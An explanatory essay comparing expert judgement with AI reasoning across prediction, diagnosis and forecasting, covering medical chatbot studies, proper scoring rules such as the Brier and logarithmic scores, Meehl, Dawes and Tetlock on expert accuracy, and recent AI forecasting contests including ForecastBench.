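# Expert judgement and AI reasoning compared: who predicts, solves, builds and explains more reliably, and how to tell

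## What is being compared, and how accuracy is scored

A doctor diagnoses a patient's headaches as migraine. The patient types the same symptoms into a chatbot, which says they could come from a bleed in the brain and advises going to hospital. At most one of the two is right, and the patient has to act before finding out which. Research comparing expert judgement with AI reasoning is about choices like this, and covers how often each side is right, on what sort of task, and how an outsider could tell. An expert here is a person with recognised training or standing in a field, whether or not anyone has measured their accuracy. The AI systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from text, answer questions and can use tools such as web search.

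In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 51% of US adults said they used AI chatbots. Of those users, half had used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 42% to learn more about a diagnosis they had received, and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor. According to Gallup, about 14 million American adults say they have skipped a visit to a healthcare provider after using AI, although only 4% of those who use it for health information strongly trust its accuracy.

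### Four abilities, four contestants

Comparing experts with AI systems requires specifying the task. Predicting means putting a probability on something nobody knows yet, such as the result of an election. Solving means finding an answer that already exists, such as the disease behind a set of symptoms or the proof of a theorem. Building means making something that works, such as software. Explaining means giving another person reasons they can use, which requires some understanding of the subject as well as a correct answer. A person can be strong at one of these and weak at another. Many good diagnosticians, for example, are poor teachers. There is no reason to assume that AI systems are more even in their abilities.

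There are also four contestants: the expert alone, the AI alone, the expert working with an AI, and the layperson working with an AI. That makes six possible pairings for each of the four abilities, so "AI is better" can mean any of about two dozen claims, even before anyone specifies which expert or which AI.

An AI working alone can score much higher than people using the same AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants could consult an LLM, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%,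 no better than the control group. This was partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the scenario. Users also often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though one had come up in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may draw more information out of their users, but in this study a model's high score when working alone was no guide to how well laypeople would do with it.

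Experts with AI are a separate case. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians. The physicians wrote better management plans with AI than without it, but even with AI they scored below leading models working alone. Both "AI helps doctors" and "AI beats doctors, even doctors with AI" would be accurate summaries of the study. Rankings can also change between tests in the same study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the best AI working alone led on most tests, but novices with AI did better than any AI alone on one. Novices with AI also beat experts on some tests and lost to them on another.

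Whether AI is reported as better or worse than humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting-contest platform Metaculus, places bots (automated forecasters built on LLMs) above the general public, about level with active forecasters and below the best ones.

### What reliability consists of

Suppose two advisers each work through the same 100 medical cases, then work through them again some weeks later.

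| | Adviser X | Adviser Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 84 |
| Average stated confidence | 99% | 85% |
| Same answer the second time | 97 | 88 |
| Errors that endanger the patient | 3 | 0 |

X has the higher average accuracy and is more consistent. Y is better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence more closely matches how often it is right, and its worst errors are milder. Which is preferable depends on how harmful their errors are. X makes seven minor errors and three dangerous ones, while Y makes sixteen, all minor. If a dangerous error is more than three times as bad as a minor one, Y is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. Most patients would consider a missed brain haemorrhage much worse than three unnecessary blood tests.

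Calibration is the easiest of these to misread. A calibrated forecaster's 70% events happen about 70% of the time. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* describes a 2024 contest in which events that the bots gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. That fault is easy to fix by lowering the forecasts. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the wet days from the dry ones. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination. Metaculus measured it as the gap between a side's average forecast on questions that turned out Yes and on those that turned out No. The gap was 36 percentage points for the Pro Forecasters, people with strong records whom the platform pays to serve as its human benchmark, and 21 for the bots, a shortfall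 that no simple adjustment can fix.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by running an AI system several times on the same task and computing (2r − 1)², where r is its success rate. A system that always solves one half of its tasks and never the other half scores 1, while a system that succeeds on every task half the time scores 0. Both are right 50% of the time, but only the first lets users learn which tasks to trust it with. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 and found that outcome consistency was still low in all of them, though calibration had improved noticeably. Bean and colleagues found an alarming case of inconsistency in which two users sent an LLM very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and it advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency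 care.

An average tends to hide the worst errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that most failures of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering) are benign, but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously 1% of the time would look fine on average. In medicine, Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a patient reading a fluent answer is unlikely to notice. Even the worst model was better than no advice, since doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

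### The Brier score

Forecasting has the best-developed methods for scoring accuracy. The most common is the Brier score. The score on each question is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here are two forecasters, Ana and Ben, on four questions.

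| Question | Happened? | Ana's p | Ana's (p − o)² | Ben's p | Ben's (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 4 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.1075 | | 0.1675 |

Ben was closer to the truth on three of the four questions but has the worse score, because the penalty for his one confident miss outweighed the gains from his three confident hits.

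Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so nobody gains on average by shading a forecast up or down. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The second term, q(1 − q), is the randomness of the event itself, which skill cannot reduce. Brier scores from two different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable, because one set may have been more predictable.

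Squared probabilities are hard to read, so ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, reports a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Ana's index is 67%, Ben's is 59%, and someone who always answered 50% would get 50%. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that did not would have leaned the right way every time but scored only 51%. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, score 68.9%. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that someone would get this score by calling one set of events 68.9% likely, all of which happened, and another set 31.1% likely, none of which did. A small technical drawback of the change of scale is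 that the index is not strictly proper. The original post said it was, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, agreed that it is not after a reader queried the claim. The ranking of forecasters stays the same.

### The logarithmic and head-to-head scores

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score instead, which is ln(p), the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is always zero or below, and higher is better. It is also proper, but it has no floor, so extreme confidence is much riskier. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates that going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong.

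The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. If one forecaster is 99% sure on four questions and right on three, and another says 50% each time, the confident forecaster does slightly better on the Brier score (0.245 against 0.25, where lower is better) but much worse on the logarithmic score (−1.16 against −0.69, where higher is better).

To compare two sides, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score. For a yes/no question it is

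100 × ln(p<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>B</sub>),

where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities that sides A and B gave to what happened. Zero means the two were equal, and a positive number favours A. The formula is the two-player case of what Metaculus calls the Peer score, a forecaster's average lead in logarithmic score over everyone else, times 100. The scaling checks out against the platform's published limits. Metaculus accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the largest possible lead should be 100 × ln(0.999/0.001), or 691, which is the figure the FAQ gives.

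Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pro Forecasters put the probability at 78% and the bots at 20%, and Musk did not go. The bots had therefore put 80% on the actual outcome and the Pros 22%, which gives the bots a head-to-head score of 100 × ln(0.80/0.22), or about +129. On the same scale, Ana scores −25 against Ben on each of the first three questions and +110 on the last, an average of +8.6. This means that Ana put about 9% more probability on the truth than Ben did, taking a geometric average, even though Ben did better on three of the four questions. Similarly, Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 contest the Pros did better on 64% of the questions but finished only just ahead, because many of the bots' wins were bigger.

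### Why one outcome settles so little

The Super Bowl result doesn't show that the bots reasoned well. Musk had gone to the previous two, so 78% may have been a sensible estimate of the chance that he would attend. Events with a 78% chance fail to happen about one time in five.

On the morning of the 2016 American presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, the New York Times 91%, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Clinton lost, so FiveThirtyEight scored best of the four, but an uninformed guess of 5% would have scored far better. Her loss is still a fair reason to distrust Princeton's 99%, because it was 28 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast. It gives little reason to prefer a forecast of 60%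 to one of 72%, since it was only 1.4 times as probable under the 60% forecast.

Telling two forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions. Suppose a series of independent events each has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 Brier points per question, but luck gives the gap on a single question a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 questions before the expected advantage is twice its standard error. The Pros and bots of spring 2026 had 99 questions in common. The patient with the headache has only one, so learning afterwards that the chatbot was right would be very little evidence about whom to believe next time.

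### Why the median beats most of its members

Forecasting contests often enter a crowd as a single contestant by taking the median of its forecasts, which gives the crowd a considerable advantage. Suppose three forecasters answer three questions, all of which turn out Yes. Each forecaster says 80% on two questions and 20% on the other, and each gives the 20% on a different question. All three have a Brier score of 0.24. The median forecast is 80% on every question, so its score is 0.04.

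On any single yes/no question, the median beats only about half the crowd, because the other half is on the side nearer the truth. It pulls ahead over many questions because the forecasters in that better half keep changing. Metaculus says its community median is less noisy and less biased than most of its individual forecasters, and updates more often. The benefit depends on people making different mistakes. If all three forecasters had relied on the same bad poll and got the same question wrong, the median would have been wrong too.

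Comparisons between AI and people can come out differently for teams than for individuals. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the median of the leading bots finished almost level with the median of the Pros, even though nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every individual bot. Pooling forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that ForecastBench compared a single LLM with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. This is a good objection, because an AI that matches that median has probably overtaken most of the individuals in the crowd. The objection is weaker when the AI entry also pools several forecasts. Many bots run inside a scaffold, software that makes a model search, split up a question or answer it several times. The best-placed open-source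 entry in the spring contest, nostreambot, submits the median of several models' forecasts by default.

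## Checking whether a field's experts have earned trust

Few experts have a Brier score. A psychiatrist or an economist has qualifications, a job title and perhaps a reputation, but none of these measures how often their judgements are right. Researchers have been checking expert judgements against outcomes since the 1920s, and the results vary widely between fields. Some experts are very accurate, while others are less accurate than a simple calculation that anyone could do by hand.

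### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, about two ways of predicting what people will do. A clinician can study the facts of a case and form a judgement, or a fixed formula can turn the facts into a prediction based on the outcomes of similar past cases. Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons, on questions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would reoffend. In almost all of them, the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians.

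*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest such comparison. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected 21 facts about men who came before the Illinois parole board, such as their age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with 16 points or more reoffended, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. When they expected a man to stay out of trouble, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the points. When they expected him to reoffend, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the points. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the points gave a prediction for everyone.

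In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians, most of them from psychology and medicine, and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that the formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 of the studies and the clinicians in eight (6%), with no clear difference in the other 65. A formula that only matches the clinicians is often good enough to use. Banks have largely handed decisions on personal loans to formulas, and Kahneman and Klein say this has made the decisions faster, cheaper and fairer.

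Formulas may do less well in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found only a limited number of studies, in which the rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. Usually one method missed fewer cases while the other raised fewer false alarms. But Grove's collection included studies in which formulas did much better than doctors at diagnosing throat infections and gut disorders, so the evidence from medicine is mixed.

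Recht argues that formulas win these contests almost by definition. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them reoffend. The best forecast from the files is 30% for everyone, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. A psychiatrist who follows hunches and says 10% for half the men and 50% for the other half will score 0.25 if the hunches are unrelated to who reoffends, which is no better than saying 50% for everyone. A formula always gives identical files the same forecast, and past cases show roughly what that forecast should be.

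This assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that the expert knows nothing useful beyond the file. The first assumption often fails. Recht points out that doctors may keep using a risk score for decades even though it stops working well within years. The second is harder to judge. In the studies Meehl reviewed, the clinicians often had more information than the formula and still predicted less accurately, so extra knowledge isn't enough on its own to beat a formula.

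### Why crude formulas do so well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even a simple formula that gives every factor the same weight can compete with experts. Suppose a university is comparing two applicants, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. To make the two scales comparable, the university first measures how many standard deviations each number is from the average for all applicants. If test scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first applicant gets +1 for the test and −1 for grades, a total of 0. The second gets −0.4 and +1, a total of 0.6, and ranks higher.

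*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared such formulas with human judges. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

| What they predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
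| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The equal-weight formula predicted better than the judges in every row. The two rows on grades are weak evidence about experts because the judges were graduate students, but the judges in the first row were 29 clinical psychologists and those in the last were a university admissions committee. Individually, only five of the 29 psychologists did better than the formula.

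Equal weights also beat the fitted weights in three of the four rows. Fitting weights to a small set of past cases picks up chance patterns in them, so Dawes recommends having at least 15 to 20 cases per factor before trying. Investing requires far more data. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) cites an estimate that an analyst choosing among 50 assets would need five centuries of it to beat an equal split reliably. Equal weighting loses little accuracy because small changes in the weights hardly affect the ranking. With two unrelated factors, predictions that double the weight on one still correlate 0.80 with predictions that double the weight on the other.

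The judges lost largely because they were inconsistent. People weigh the same evidence differently from case to case, so a test result that seems decisive in one file counts for little in the next. The evidence for this is the column of imitations. Researchers used each judge's past answers to work out the average weight the judge gave each factor, then applied those same weights to every case. The imitation was more accurate than the person for 26 of the 29 psychologists.

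Dawes also tried weights picked at random, keeping only the direction of each factor, and these did about as well as the imitations of the judges or better. The judges knew which factors to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, but their sense of which factors mattered most added little. So the imitations' results don't show that the judges had good policies and applied them badly.

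None of these predictions was very good. The admissions formula's correlation with later ratings was only 0.4, against 0.2 for the committee. A dean dismissed the formula because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the rest. Much of a 20-year-old's future career may depend on luck.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock put political experts to a similar test. Over almost 20 years, about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. According to Collins, a typical question in *Expert Political Judgment* offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

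Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner summarise the results in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Qualifications, access to classified information and political ideology did not separate the better experts from the worse.

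Forecasters' accuracy was related to their style of thinking. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, after a line of Greek poetry in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. These experts applied a single theory to many different subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible. The foxes combined several theories and were more willing to say "maybe". Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better and occasionally beat the extrapolation rule too. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Foxes were also better at changing their minds. Collins reports that they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%.

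People who quote this study as proof that experts are useless overstate it. Collins concludes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts are bad but others are worse, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock is too hard on experts. Gardner and Tetlock say that knowledge helps up to about the level of someone who reads a serious newspaper attentively, and that a doctorate adds very little after that. If they are right, an expert's forecast is useful mainly to someone who doesn't follow the news.

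Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, funded a tournament in which five teams forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, started with 2,400 volunteers, tried training them and having them work in teams, and combined their forecasts statistically. Each year it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and had them work together. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* describes superforecasters as reasonably clever and open-minded, with a decent grasp of basic statistics. They start from how often similar events have happened and revise their forecasts frequently.

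People selected for their past results may only have been lucky. If all 2,400 volunteers had been guessing, 48 of them would still have finished in the top 2%. But the superforecasters have stayed ahead on new questions, which luck alone would not explain. On questions they answered in 2024, they scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's Brier Index, compared with 62.8 for ordinary people, according to Harford. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097 and 0.138, so the superforecasters' squared errors were about 30% smaller. This record is a better reason to trust them than any qualification Tetlock's original experts had. The best AI forecasters now score about the same as the superforecasters.

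### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment has to be regular, so that certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The two had come to the subject with opposite experiences. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates for officer training would do well, but the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders who could take in a burning building and usually thought of only one plan, because the first was good enough.

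Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using by asking them about particular cases. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

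An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because a wrong intuition feels much like a right one. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and so confirmed the hunches.

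Weather forecasting meets the conditions well. Forecasters make thousands of predictions in a career and find out the next day whether it rained. Gardner and Tetlock rank them among the best-calibrated professions, but they predict temperature and rain better than hail, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. Chess is even more regular because the rules never change and every game produces a result. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that masters practise for about 10,000 hours and learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

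Psychotherapists get good feedback on only some of their judgements. A therapist sees at once how a client reacts to a question, and can get good at judging what to say next. But therapists find out slowly and incompletely, if at all, how clients are doing years later, and it's hard to tell whether the therapy made the difference. So a therapist who is excellent in sessions may have no special ability to predict who will relapse, and may not realise it. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are uneven in this way. An auditor, for instance, may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud.

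Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Feedback takes years, and by then the circumstances that produced the forecast have gone. Kahneman and Klein call the task "simply impossible", but Tetlock's results suggest that this is a little too strong for political forecasting in general. Statistical models beat random guessing, which they could not have done if political events had no regularities. Those regularities seem to be weak, such as the tendency of things to stay as they are, and a formula applies weak regularities more consistently than a person does.

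A formula can still beat an expert when both conditions hold. In one experiment that Dawes describes, people estimated values that researchers had assigned to ellipses by a fixed rule, and learned the right answer after each attempt. Their estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, far higher than for any of the judges in the table above, but an equal-weight formula reached 0.97.

### Broken legs

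Experts are useful before any formula exists, because somebody has to decide which question to ask, what the possible answers are and which facts bear on them. Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. Dawes reports a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived. The doctors had recorded the right features but combined them badly, since a formula using those same features did predict survival.

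Experts also know things that no dataset contains, as the nurses did. According to a talk summary from the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock was asked who had been most accurate about the Iraq War, and the answer was the regional experts. This is a single case picked out afterwards, but knowing a country well probably helps at least sometimes.

Meehl's own example of what a formula can miss is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday Glotz has a broken leg. The formula still gives 90%, while anyone who has seen the cast would put the chance close to zero. This is a weakness of formulas that more data on Glotz's past Fridays would not fix.

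How much experts gain by overruling a formula depends on how often they make exceptions that turn out to be wrong. Over 100 Fridays, someone who always predicts that Glotz will go to the cinema will be right 90 times. A colleague who departs from that rule only on the two Fridays when Glotz's leg is in plaster will be right 92 times. If the colleague also makes exceptions on ten other Fridays because Glotz looks tired, and Glotz stays at home on three of them, that adds three correct predictions and loses seven, for a total of 88. With yes-or-no predictions, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the exceptions are right more than half the time.

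Meehl's answer was to count the exceptions. When a clinician says a patient is different, someone can check how often that clinician was right when making the same claim before. Until those counts exist, Kahneman and Klein's work suggests which exceptions to take seriously. Experts can be good at noticing when a case doesn't fit the usual pattern, and they can often point to what doesn't fit. They are much worse at judging whether their feeling of certainty is justified. They therefore have good reason to overrule a statistical table when they can point to a fact such as a plaster cast, but not when they only feel surer than usual.

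Recht objects more broadly that scoring by averages leaves out things that matter to the person concerned. A judge deciding on parole may care about fairness as well as the risk of reoffending, and a formula that predicts only reoffending can't settle how to weigh the two. This supports the judge's right to decide, but it doesn't make the judge better at predicting who will reoffend. The judge could use the formula for that part.

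### What to ask

Because skill varies within professions, the following questions are about the particular task: predicting relapse, say, rather than practising psychotherapy.

1. **Is there a scored record?** It should include every prediction over some period, written down before the outcome. A list of successes is worth little, since anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right. Most professionals have no such record, though Dawes suggested that clinicians keep one on their own patients.
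2. **How soon does the expert find out about mistakes?** If the answer is hours or days, and the expert has seen many cases, their judgement may be good even though nobody has scored it. If it is years or never, experience mostly adds confidence.
3. **How well does a simple rule do on the same cases?** The rule might be "no change", the usual frequency of the event, or a few relevant facts with equal weights. An expert on Professor Glotz who is right on 88% of Fridays sounds impressive until one learns that "always at the cinema" is right on 90%.

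## How AI systems score against the best human forecasters

AI forecasters have scored track records, which most experts lack. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus both score AI systems against people with outstanding records at predicting events that have not happened yet. The Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and Metaculus compares a team of bots with its Pro Forecasters. The people were ahead in both contests in 2025, but by summer 2026 neither contest showed a statistically reliable difference between the people and the AI systems.

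### How an AI forecaster arrives at a number

The best entries do much more than put the question to a chatbot once. A good example is the AIA Forecaster, which comes from the AI lab of the investment firm Bridgewater. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *AIA Forecaster*. Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its meeting next month. (The figures in this example are invented.)

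The system starts several agents, each a separate run of an LLM with access to a news search. Each agent decides what to look up and uses the results to choose its next search. If the bank's last statement mentions wages, for example, the agent might look up the latest wage figures. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a system that instead starts by breaking the question into sub-questions and writing search queries for them, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's bot tournament in spring 2026, runs several search services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question.

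Cassi's system filters what it finds for relevance and recency, because old news can make a forecast badly wrong. Tests on past questions must also block anything newer than the forecast date, which Alur and colleagues found surprisingly hard to enforce.

Each agent then turns its evidence into a probability. A sensible starting point is a base rate, such as how often the bank has cut rates when inflation was near its present level. Metaculus takes a similar approach in instructing its own bots. Before giving a number, the LLM has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, which fits Tetlock's findings.

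A single run may miss a crucial fact, use the wrong base rate or give an odd result by chance, so some developers combine several forecasts. Suppose five agents give 85%, 80%, 80%, 75% and 30%. The average is 70% and the median is 80%. On ForecastBench, xAI averaged eight forecasts from one model, while Cassi combined forecasts from two models. Alur and colleagues tried showing all the forecasts to an LLM and asking it for a final forecast, but the results were substantially less accurate than the plain average because the LLM gave too much weight to outliers. It worked better to have a supervising agent find where the others disagreed and run new searches to settle the disagreement. In the example above, the supervisor might find that the 30% forecast relied on a speech from last year, and settle on 80%.

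The final step corrects for excessive caution. Alur and colleagues found that LLMs pull their forecasts towards 50%, so an event with a true chance of 85% may get only 60%. They used Platt scaling to push forecasts away from 50%. In its simplest form, Platt scaling raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 8 to 1, or 89%, while a forecast of 50% stays the same. Raising 80% to 89% improves the expected Brier score only if events the system rates at 80% happen more than about 84% of the time.

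Cassi leaves this step out because Bastani and colleagues found that current LLMs are already fairly well calibrated. On questions from prediction platforms, the system instead compares its forecast with the market price and lets an LLM revise the forecast if the two are far apart. They report that this improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, though the improvement comes from other people's forecasts.

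Both the model and its scaffold, the software around it, affect the score. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes 65 of the platform's own bots, which used the same instructions with different LLMs. In eight pairs of bots that shared a model, the one that reasoned for longer before answering always scored higher. Changing the search service made no clear difference. The best of these simple bots fell from second of 96 to 18th of 173 in the year to spring 2026, as bots with more elaborate scaffolds overtook it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised forecasters. The contest results therefore may not apply to answers from an ordinary chatbot.

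### ForecastBench and the July 2026 result

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of its market scores. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. An example is whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today. The other half are market questions from four forecasting platforms. For each of these, forecasters see the platform's own probability from ten days before their forecasts are due.

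The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgement about one-off events. On dataset questions, it helps to look up figures and work out base rates, which suits LLMs.

Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the newest models have not answered any of the same questions. The institute therefore adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty, using forecasters who answered both sets as a link. Here is a simplified version with invented scores and a single linking model.

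| | Brier score on 2024 questions | Brier score on 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | |
| New AI system | | 0.08 |
| Older model that answered both | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The new system has a better raw score than the superforecasters, but the older model's scores suggest that the 2026 questions were easier. The superforecasters beat the older model by 0.05 and the new system beat it by 0.04, so the superforecasters are 0.01 ahead after adjusting for question difficulty.

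This works only if the older model is equally good at both sets. A model trained in 2024 may do worse on 2026 questions because its training data contains less information relevant to 2026. That would make the new questions look harder than they were and give the new system too much credit. The problem grows with the number of years between the two sets.

At the start of 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, a gap that Bastani and colleagues equated to about a year of AI progress. If the trend continued, they expected AI systems to catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

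The best AI system was Cassi's, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for its comparison with the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would finish at least this far ahead by luck 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%, so there was somewhat more reason to think they were still behind the superforecasters.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. The change was quick, as the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 at some point after the institute adopted the Brier Index in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In early results from July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

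The institute cautioned that its statistical link to the 2024 superforecasters becomes less reliable with time, that the scores may change as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error for many of the systems overlap substantially. It concluded that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters to governments, charities and businesses, replied to the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with the superforecasters' fixed record from July 2024. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions with one another and revise their answers as news comes in, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in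 which teams did better than individuals.

The benchmark uses the superforecasters' median forecast, which benefits from pooling but not from discussion and updating, so the objection that they worked alone is only partly right. An AI system that matches the median may still be behind a team of superforecasters working as they usually do.

The age of the baseline matters mainly because of the statistical link. There is no obvious reason why superforecasters would have become worse since 2024. They may well have become better, because top forecasters now use AI to find information and check their analysis, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A new round will need a rule on whether they may use AI during the test. If they may, the institute will be comparing AI systems with people who use AI.

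Good Judgment also criticises the questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says anyone could answer these from sports or climate databases, and its clients ask about harder things, such as new geopolitical risks with little data. This limits what the result covers but doesn't make the comparison unfair, because superforecasters can use databases too.

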